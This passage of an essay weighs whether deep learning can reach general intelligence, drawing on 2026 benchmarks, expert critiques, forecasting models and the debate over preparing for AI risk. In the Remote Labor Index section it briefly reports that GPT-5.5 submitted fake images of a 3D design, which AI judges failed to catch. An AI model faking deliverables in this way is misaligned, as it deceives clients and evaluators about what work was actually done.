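The survey also asked about symbolic methods, which bears more directly on the claim about neural networks. Scientific American reports that the vast majority of respondents thought neural networks alone would not be enough to match human intelligence. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would require at least 50% symbolic techniques, while 38.2% put the minimum at 25% or less. These percentages are hard to interpret because there is no standard way to measure what fraction of a language model running Python is symbolic, and 50% could refer to the code, the computation or the importance of each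 part.

A more recent survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), asked experts and people with strong forecasting records about AGI dates and which factors will enable or block it. A forecast date alone cannot show what a panelist thinks of current methods, because a late date fits equally well with believing that they will lead to AGI slowly or that they will fail and something else will replace them. To distinguish these beliefs, a survey would have to list the methods it counts as current and ask whether scaling them up, without adding anything else, would be enough.

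## The abilities deep learning is said to lack

The best support for the third premise would be an ability that general intelligence requires and deep learning cannot acquire. Critics have proposed several. Ng thought machines needed far too many examples, Marcus thought they could not handle abstractions outside their training data, and LeCun believed systems trained on text could not cope with the physical world. Others object that a language model stops learning when its training ends. Researchers can test all these claims, and as of late 2026 the results vary widely by ability.

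### Learning from few examples

In 2015, Ng told Splinter that computer programs translated worse than people and had needed far more text to learn how.

The complaint about quality is out of date. In 2018 Microsoft researchers reported that their program translated Chinese news sentences into English as well as professionals did. Critics soon found that judges who read whole documents still preferred the human versions, partly because the program had translated each sentence in isolation. Language models can process a whole document at once, and by 2024 general-purpose ones were among the strongest entrants in the field's main annual competition. They also got around the shortage of parallel text by learning each language mostly from ordinary writing, with comparatively few translated sentences to connect the two.

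The complaint about quantity still holds. Estimates of how much speech children hear vary, but 10 million words a year is generous, which makes 100 million by the age of ten. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model it released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, the comparison is

15 trillion × 0.75 ≈ 11 trillion words

11 trillion ÷ 100 million ≈ 110,000

The model was therefore trained on 110,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has heard. The comparison is a little unfair, because the model also learned several languages, programming and a good deal of law and medicine. But even if it learned a thousand times as much as the child, it needed about 110 times as many words for the same amount of knowledge.

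LeCun has argued that this way of counting leaves out most of what a child takes in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes a second. That adds up to roughly 10^15 bytes, about 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model. However, children born blind also learn to speak well, so sight cannot explain most of the difference in how people and machines learn language.

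Models learn much faster after training. In 2018, Marcus illustrated human learning with the invented word "schmister", defined as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. People can use the word after one definition. Marcus wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning abstractions that way, but today's chatbots routinely do so.

In 2024 Google ran a test closer to Ng's example, giving its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Other researchers later found that such models gain mostly from the grammar book's example sentences and very little from its explanations, so they may not learn a language the way a linguist would. Still, a few hundred sentences are a tiny fraction of what the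 programs of 2015 needed.

Ng was right that machines and people learn differently, but this does not show that machines need to learn as people do to reach the same level. Language models became good translators even though they still need much more data than people do. The need for data matters more where little data exists, as with a rare disease or a new physical skill.

### Abstraction and reasoning

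Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning in 2018. It needed too much data, transferred poorly to new situations, and had no natural way to represent nested structure, such as a clause within a clause. It struggled to infer what a text implied but did not state, made little use of existing knowledge, could not tell causes from correlations, and depended on a stable world. People could not see how it worked or fully trust its answers, and engineers found it hard to build on.

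He traced many of these problems to a single weakness, that networks do well on inputs close to their training examples but badly on those further away. His evidence included a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to output whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks got some even numbers right that were not in the training data but failed on all the odd ones. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the networks had learned to always output 0 as the last digit. Given 15 (1111), for example, they answered 14 (1110). Adding more units or layers did not help.

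Larger systems had similar trouble in 2017. Robin Jia and Percy Liang added an irrelevant sentence to passages that question-answering programs had to read, and the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%.

Marcus qualified most of his claims with "thus far", so they described the systems of 2018. But he also thought some problems were beyond the scope of deep learning, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or how to free a rope from the spokes of a bicycle. "No training set will tell us that," he wrote. Language models now answer both questions easily. His complaints about opacity and reliability have held up better, though people are opaque and unreliable too, so these faults alone don't rule out general intelligence.

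Chollet's ARC tests measure reasoning on unfamiliar problems. A puzzle in the first two versions has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers helps little. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, uses games. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of legal actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed when they first saw the game. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than people needed.

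In the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, the winning entry scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later the winner scored 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster:

| Date in 2026 | Best score on ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.51% | Zeng and colleagues |
| July | 7.78% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Zeng and colleagues |
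| September | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) | ARC Prize |
| December | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) | Faisal |

With software that preserves its reasoning between moves, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%.

Making pretrained networks larger was not enough to achieve this. In March 2026, language models that answered without reasoning step by step still did poorly on the first and easiest ARC test. This fits Ng's 2023 view of scaling.

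Some of the low scores came from the test software rather than the models. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks of points and lines, yet it did badly at these simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the two settings, which keep the model's earlier reasoning and compress the history when it grows too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up, but Sol finished all six levels with both settings on. The model's weights were the same both times, so its original score didn't prove that it lacked an ability.

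ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking it. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily vindicating", since he had spent nearly a decade arguing for symbolic models of the world. But he said that nobody knew how robust the ability was, and that success on ARC did not prove AGI. He expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where a computer can check the answer.

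Some results support combining the two approaches. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a puzzle solver without any neural network. It scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and 31.53% on the competition leaderboard when they combined it with the best neural entry of 2025. The leading systems of 2026 scored much higher with a trained network that writes its own programs. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 using a language model with public weights and four modest GPUs. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training, with no single decisive component, which counts against the view that progress depends on one missing idea.

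Mathematics tests longer chains of reasoning. When Epoch AI introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, leading models solved under 2% of its problems. Less than two years later, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had solved nearly all the problems in the benchmark's harder Tier 4.

The Riemann hypothesis is a much harder test because nobody knew the answer. It concerns the function

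ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. Apart from a well-understood set at the negative even numbers, the hypothesis places all of the function's zeros on a single line, where the real part of s is ½. This determines how closely the prime numbers follow their average density. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

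No training text contained this proof, so networks are clearly not confined to the neighbourhood of their examples, as Marcus's small ones were. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", but Alpöge guided the approach at first, so the result is weaker evidence about whether a model can choose a promising line of attack alone. The result is also consistent with Marcus's newer, narrower warning, because Lean immediately flags a failed step and nothing similar exists for a business plan.

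The proof is harder to reconcile with an argument that LeCun has often made against models that write one token at a time. If each token has an independent chance e of taking the answer irreversibly off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If the chance of an error is 0.01% per token, the chance of an error-free output is 37% for 10,000 tokens and 0.005% for 100,000. The arithmetic is correct, but errors can be reversed. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, and a proof checker catches many of those they miss.

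Ng expected machines to become creative eventually, though he told Splinter that it might take hundreds of years. The organisers of ARC now want to measure something like creativity. According to Faisal, they plan to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

### Learning after training ends

A language model's weights normally stay fixed once developers release it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this is a serious obstacle to replacing human workers. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by having a student play once, make a mistake and leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and a new student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play. However good the notes are, the students won't learn much this way. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for storing new long-term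 memories, which reflects the same concern.

Developers could keep adjusting the weights, but new learning tends to damage old learning. Suppose a training step reduces the loss on a new task. To a first approximation, the loss on an old task changes by

change in L_old ≈ −η × (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

where η is the step size and ∇L is the list of slopes of a loss with respect to every weight. If the two lists mostly agree, the old task benefits too. If they point in opposite directions, the product is negative and the old loss rises, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Companies also serve millions of people with the same weights, so one customer's corrections could affect everybody else.

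It does not follow that a system with fixed weights cannot learn. We can write such a system as two rules:

answer = f(w, m, question)

new m = g(w, m, experience)

The memory m changes while the weights w stay fixed. Ordinary computers work the same way, running new programs without any change to their circuits. With enough memory and suitable rules, such a system could in principle carry out any learning procedure a computer can run, so the useful question is how well present models learn through text and files.

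They do this quite well over hours. In Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-3, each agent uses short bursts of action to test guesses about a game, then saves the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any reusable code. The agent can consult these files after earlier text has left its context window. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games.

A robotics experiment suggests that a model without such a record can get stuck repeating a failed action. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra had to put a block into a box in four different layouts. It succeeded in all four with its history and in two without it. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement. Four layouts are very few, but we would expect this pattern from a model with no memory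 of its last attempt.

Some researchers do change the weights during a test. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small transformer trained from scratch for an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles, including the worked examples in the test. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Vakde considers learning from few samples the most important problem in AI. However, a small network trained for one task has little to forget, so this does not solve the problem of forgetting for a large model that must keep its other skills.

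The evidence contradicts the strong claim that fixed weights make learning impossible. A weaker version of Patel's objection still stands, because a worker improves over months and picks up habits that are hard to write down. A test of a few hours cannot establish whether notes would be enough for a model to do the same. Ng's Turing-AGI Test, which lasts several days, would come closer.

### The physical world

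LeCun doubts that text alone can teach a machine how the physical world behaves. He often points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Predicting the next token works for text because a model can give a probability to every possible token, but it cannot list every possible next frame of a video. Most of the detail in a video, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, is impossible to predict and doesn't matter.

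LeCun would therefore have a network predict a summary of what comes next. An encoder E turns a scene into a list of numbers, and a predictor P uses the present scene x and an action a to estimate the encoding of the next scene y. Training reduces

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

which is the squared distance between the predicted summary and the real one. It needs a further rule, because otherwise the encoder could bring the error to zero by describing every scene identically. A robot with a good model of this kind could try out actions in the model before moving.

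Language models have nevertheless become surprisingly good at controlling robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on ten household and light industrial tasks, using a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each task in five scenes and could keep only the notes and code it wrote, much like Patel's saxophone students. It then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

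GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

Models are also getting better at controlling real robots, which is harder. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports on a benchmark by the robotics company XDOF, in which a two-armed robot attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 19.6%, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

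Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general language models first and second in its index of robot control, ahead of every system designed for robots. The best system reliably completed 43% of the tasks on five long-running benchmarks, up from 25% three months earlier. Playground, which offers to evaluate companies' models, acknowledges that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

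*Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes Brooks as saying that language "is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." The new results show that this is too strong, but the failures fit part of it. 新智元 reports a comparison in which four leading language models beat specialised robot systems at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to one of them at general handling of objects. A model recognised a cooking pot but picked it up awkwardly until someone told it to hold the handles.

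A robot's performance also depends heavily on how the model connects to it. Before GPT-6 came out, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move. Success in the second setup depends on the controller as well as the language model.

Some predictions about robots have also been too pessimistic. The designer of a set of tests for humanoids told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Robots did both by sight, after learning from hundreds of demonstrations. That is a success for deep learning, but it also illustrates the need for data that Ng complained about. LeCun may still be right that learning from observation is a better way to acquire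 physical skills, but the claim that language models can't deal with the physical world at all is no longer tenable.

### Breadth in paid work

A system with general intelligence should also be able to do many kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI agents on freelance projects commissioned by clients. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) describes its 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

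| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which puts both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

Part of the gain by July came from the software around the model. One agent did the work while another inspected it as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 a project, compared with $50 for the others. It attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the test, but it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed the other 22.

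Human judging makes the index expensive but more trustworthy. The Center for AI Safety tried AI judges, which overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D design, and a judge could discover that they were fake only by opening the design file. The AI judges had trouble with the same professional software as the AI workers did.

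The automation rate of 41.3% applies to the projects in the index, not to jobs as a whole. The projects come with a written brief and the necessary files, whereas much ordinary work consists of finding out what a client wants, persuading colleagues, or remembering what went wrong last month. The index leaves out physical work. It also counts every project equally, so it doesn't measure how much of a particular person's job an agent could take over.

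Epoch AI has tried to answer that by testing models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks such as graphic design and planning a research project, and marked the results by the standards they apply to people. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the newest from the same two companies, and none met the standard expected of an employee. The tasks come from one small research organisation, but the results suggest that a model can do most of a piece of work and still leave a person to finish it.

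The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is strong evidence against the idea that deep learning can produce only narrow systems.

### Relativity from the physics of 1911

According to Kanchwala, Hassabis has proposed a test of invention. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

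The date is well chosen because most of what Einstein needed was already known. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces. Einstein had recognised in 1907 that a person in free fall feels no gravity, and in 1911 he predicted that the sun would bend starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted. The finished theory accounts for Mercury's motion and roughly doubles the predicted bending of starlight, so examiners could check the model's answer against exact numbers.

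The test would be difficult to run fairly. A footnote added later to a scanned book could reveal part of the answer, and so could a question from an examiner who knows which facts matter. The model would also have far less text than today's models, so it might fail because it learns inefficiently, even if it could have invented the theory with more data.

A pass would be very strong evidence that deep learning can produce new concepts. Almost nobody alive in 1911 could have derived the theory, so a failure would be much weaker evidence that deep learning lacks general intelligence.

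## Whether having no known path means general intelligence is far off

Even if deep learning lacks something that general intelligence requires, and nobody knows how to supply it, that alone doesn't show that general intelligence is far away or that it is too early to do useful work on its dangers. Many people draw both conclusions, and both are part of Ng's best-known remark about AI.

Montgomery (2023), in *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated*, quotes Ng's 2015 remark. Ng acknowledged that there could be "a race of killer robots in the far future", but he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil, for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. A year later, he added that people had not even landed on the planet yet.

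His reasons were that AI was still very limited and that nobody could predict the next breakthrough. He also wrote in 2016 that fear of killer AI was already causing policy makers to spend resources on "a phantom". Lynch (2017) reports that he complained the fear was hiding a more serious problem, which was that people would lose their jobs to software.

### Rutherford and the chain reaction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, has used an episode from physics to answer the claim that general intelligence is far off because there is no known path to it. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next day and thought of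 the nuclear chain reaction while walking through London. If a neutron strikes a nucleus and releases two more neutrons, each of those can strike another nucleus, so the number of reactions doubles at every step.

The leading expert in the field therefore saw no path the day before someone else found one. We can't tell from this story how often this happens, because experts have also dismissed plenty of ideas that never worked, and few people tell stories about those.

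A better reason for caution is that nobody knows the path to a breakthrough beforehand, whether it is a day or a century away. Ignorance of the path is about equally likely in both cases, so it is weak evidence of how far off general intelligence is.

Szilard's idea was also incomplete, because he did not know which element would sustain the reaction. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence in December 1938 that uranium nuclei split, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in December 1942, nine years after Szilard's walk. AI might likewise need years of development after someone finds the missing idea. The delay could be shorter, though, because AI companies already have the chips, money and staff to try a promising idea at large scale.

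### A constant yearly chance

A simple model shows what follows if breakthroughs are unpredictable. Suppose that one idea is missing, and that each year there is the same chance p that someone finds it. The chance that it arrives within t years is

1 − (1 − p)^t

If p is 5%, the chance within five years is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. The median wait is the t at which 0.95^t equals one half:

t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 years

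The average wait is longer, at 20 years, because a few waits are very long. To be 90% sure of covering the true date, with a 5% chance of missing it at each end, a forecaster would have to give a range of about one to 58 years.

In this model, the most likely year for the breakthrough is the first one. Every later year is less likely, because the idea must have failed to turn up in all the years before it. The breakthrough also comes without warning, and if ten years pass without it, the median remaining wait is still 13.5 years.

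Unpredictability therefore supports a wide spread of dates and not a late one. Someone who expects a late date has to argue that the yearly chance is low or that several ideas are missing:

| What is missing | Median wait | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One idea, 10% a year | 6.6 years | 41% | 88% |
| One idea, 5% a year | 13.5 years | 23% | 64% |
| One idea, 1% a year | 69 years | 5% | 18% |
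| Two ideas at 5% a year each, sought at the same time | 24 years | 5% | 41% |
| Two ideas at 5% a year each, the second out of reach until someone finds the first | 33 years | 2% | 26% |

The last two rows are probably the best defence of Ng's position, since in 2023 he spoke of "breakthroughs" in the plural. But he would still need a reason to think that several ideas are missing and that none of the ideas found since 2015 was one of them.

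Nobody knows the yearly chance either, which widens the spread further. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. The chance of a breakthrough within five years is still 23%, but the chance of waiting more than 50 years rises from 8% to 31%.

In this version, a long run of failure does count as evidence for a late date. Twenty years without the idea would make the lower rate much more likely and reduce the chance of a breakthrough in the next five years to about 10%. Sceptics could fairly have pointed to such a run during the slow decades of AI research. A run like that is harder to see in the years since 2015, which include the transformer and reasoning models.

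The yearly chance may also be rising if AI is speeding up research as much as METR's estimate suggests. A slowdown in spending would tend to lower it.

### Forecasts and what they are forecasts of

Some forecasters have asked experts how much of the distance to human-level AI the field has covered, then assumed the same pace for the rest. *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, a 2020 talk by Bergal, compares two such surveys. The economist Robin Hanson asked people who had worked in their subfields for at least 20 years, and their answers implied that human-level AI was 300 to 400 years away. A larger survey by Katja Grace and others gave 36 years, or about 140 among respondents with 20 years' experience. Bergal suggests that the longer estimates reflect slow progress in the preceding decades, and that extrapolating from recent years gives a much earlier date.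 The method is unreliable because AI research has not progressed at a steady pace.

Most forecasters simply give a date. In 2018 the writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent AI researchers and entrepreneurs and encouraged them to guess when human-level AI would arrive. *When Will Science Achieve AI* reports that the average guess was 2099. Only two people let Ford publish their names with their guesses. Kurzweil said around 2029, and Brooks said 2200. Several others thought it might take less than 20 years, so the group disagreed much more than the average suggests.

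The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 without that assumption, so these experts did not think AGI was more likely than not by then.

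The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slowed development. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give it up, even if they were the best in the world. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

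Shane Legg of Google DeepMind uses a lower standard, "minimal AGI", which means an AI that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Full AGI, which could also invent scientific theories or compose symphonies, would follow three to six years later. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

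| Date made | Forecaster | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Ford's interviewees | Human-level AI | Average guess 2099 |
| February 2026 | Ng, in PYMNTS | Any intellectual task a person can do, including learning to drive a truck | Many decades away |
| April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Better than 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work, at limited cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
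| April–May 2026 | The same panel's superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| November 2026 | Legg | Cognitive tasks that most people typically do | Over 50% before 2028 |

The forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently. A system could meet Legg's standard without being able to learn to drive a truck, which Ng requires. But definitions can't explain why the panel's experts expect AGI so much later than Lifland and colleagues do. Lifland and colleagues set the harder target, since they require a system to surpass top experts rather than the 90th percentile. The panel also limits cost and requires a majority to agree that AGI exists, but those conditions seem unlikely to take two decades to meet.

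The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report on Anthropic. Its near-term forecasts were already proving too slow. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

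Lifland and colleagues, on the other hand, have changed their minds quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved their forecasts for automated coding more than a year earlier. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change. The large shift came less than three months later, mostly because of METR's estimate that AI was accelerating progress at Anthropic. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%. It is reasonable to update a lot on such a surprise, but the new dates depend heavily on one uncertain estimate about one company.

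Legg has hardly changed his forecast. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* traces his even odds on AGI by 2028 to a 2011 blog post, written before deep learning had taken off. If minimal AGI does arrive by 2028, his will be one of the best long-range forecasts anyone has made in the field, though with so many people making forecasts, at least one was likely to be close.

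Ng gives no probabilities. If we read "many decades" as a median of 50 years and assume general intelligence has a constant yearly chance of arriving, that chance is 1.4%, which still implies 7% within five years and 13% within ten. He may believe the near-term chance is much lower, but then he needs evidence that the next few years are especially unpromising.

### How earlier forecasts have turned out

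Early forecasts were often far too optimistic. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Marvin Minsky's 1970 claim that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. In 1988 Moravec expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010, a decade or more before the dates he gave in 1998. Like the story about Rutherford, the archive is a selection of one kind of mistake. It lists only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so it can't show how often optimists were wrong.

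Recent forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have forecast well.

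Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers asked when AI would solve an open problem of the stature of a Millennium Prize problem, and the median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026. Todd, who had argued in 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030, had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. He had also predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

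He blames part of this on treating exponential progress as linear. When scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects the next gain to be another two points will predict progress that is far too slow.

These results are a moderate reason to distrust the forecasters' late dates for AGI. Todd's 18 months cover a single burst of progress, so the many misses are closer to one repeated mistake than to independent failures. The scoring was also informal in places, and most of the forecasts concern benchmarks and revenue, not general intelligence. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far, which matters for targets such as the panel's that are about doing people's jobs.

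Other reviews are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found the median forecasts fairly good. For example, forecasters predicted a FrontierMath score of 40% and the result was 40.7%, but their forecast for a computer security test was 20 percentage points too low. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey from several years earlier in which AI researchers predicted when 32 milestones would be reached, and judged the forecasts "just right" overall. But the blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts.

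People also tend to be overconfident, whatever they predict. Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answers to questions about AI by 2027. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could fall within more than half of them. AI researchers seem to have done better on AGI. According to PYMNTS, their median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, but they also gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2027.

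### Whether it is too early to work on the dangers

Russell and Ng agree on more than their dispute suggests. In a 2020 interview with Woodson of the Carnegie Council, Russell said that the technology of the day would not surpass human intelligence until researchers had solved several major problems, such as combining knowledge with learning and making decisions over long timescales. He was worried because people were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in something they had no idea how to control.

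In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell rejects the comparison between worrying about superintelligent AI and worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He points out that the Mars worry seems absurd because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, whereas companies are trying to build ever more capable AI. He prefers to compare their efforts to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat on arrival.

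Russell's version of the analogy doesn't answer people who think deep learning can't lead to general intelligence, because building a ship doesn't prove that it will reach Mars. It does correct Ng's version on how much warning there would be. Overpopulation would develop slowly, long after the first landing, and the settlers would see it coming, whereas a lack of air would kill the first crew. Which of these dangers AI resembles depends on how quickly a new system could become dangerous, and neither analogy settles that.

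Russell argues more generally that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin. TIME recounts another of his comparisons, in which aliens email humanity that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends back an out-of-office reply. According to Overcoming Bias' *Russell’s Human Compatible*, he considers the task so large that he would start "even eighty years in advance".

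In the constant-chance model, a distant median date makes preparation less urgent, but delay still raises the chance that AGI arrives before preparation is finished. The figures here assume that preparation takes ten years and that the missing idea leads to AGI at once. If the chance of finding that idea is 5% a year, the chance that AGI arrives first is 40% if work starts now and 64% if it starts in ten years. At 1% a year, where the median wait is 69 years, the same delay raises the chance from 10% to 18%.

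This calculation assumes that a year of work today is as useful as a year of work later, and the best reply from Ng's side is to challenge that assumption. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's orbit and estimate its mass, but if general intelligence depends on an idea that nobody has had, safety researchers don't know what kind of system they are trying to make safe. If only a fifth of today's work carried over to the eventual design, ten years of early effort would save only two years of later work.

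Some early safety work has been used in later systems. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind who were looking for a safer way to give machines goals developed an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI applied to its chatbots five years later. Russell's own proposal, which is meant to apply to any design, is to build machines that are uncertain what people want, so that they ask permission and let people switch them off. But he acknowledged in 2020 that the learning algorithms this would require did not yet exist.

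Ng's other reply is that talk of extinction does harm by misdirecting attention. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, he told a US Senate forum in 2023 that such talk was discouraging students from entering AI and could distract Congress and the White House, which have limited time for the subject, from AI products that were already risky. Bergal adds that if people who worry about AI persuade the public that advanced AI will arrive soon and it does not, fewer will listen when the danger is close. These harms are real, but they come mostly from public alarm. A small group of researchers could study how to control advanced AI without frightening students or taking up much of Congress's time.

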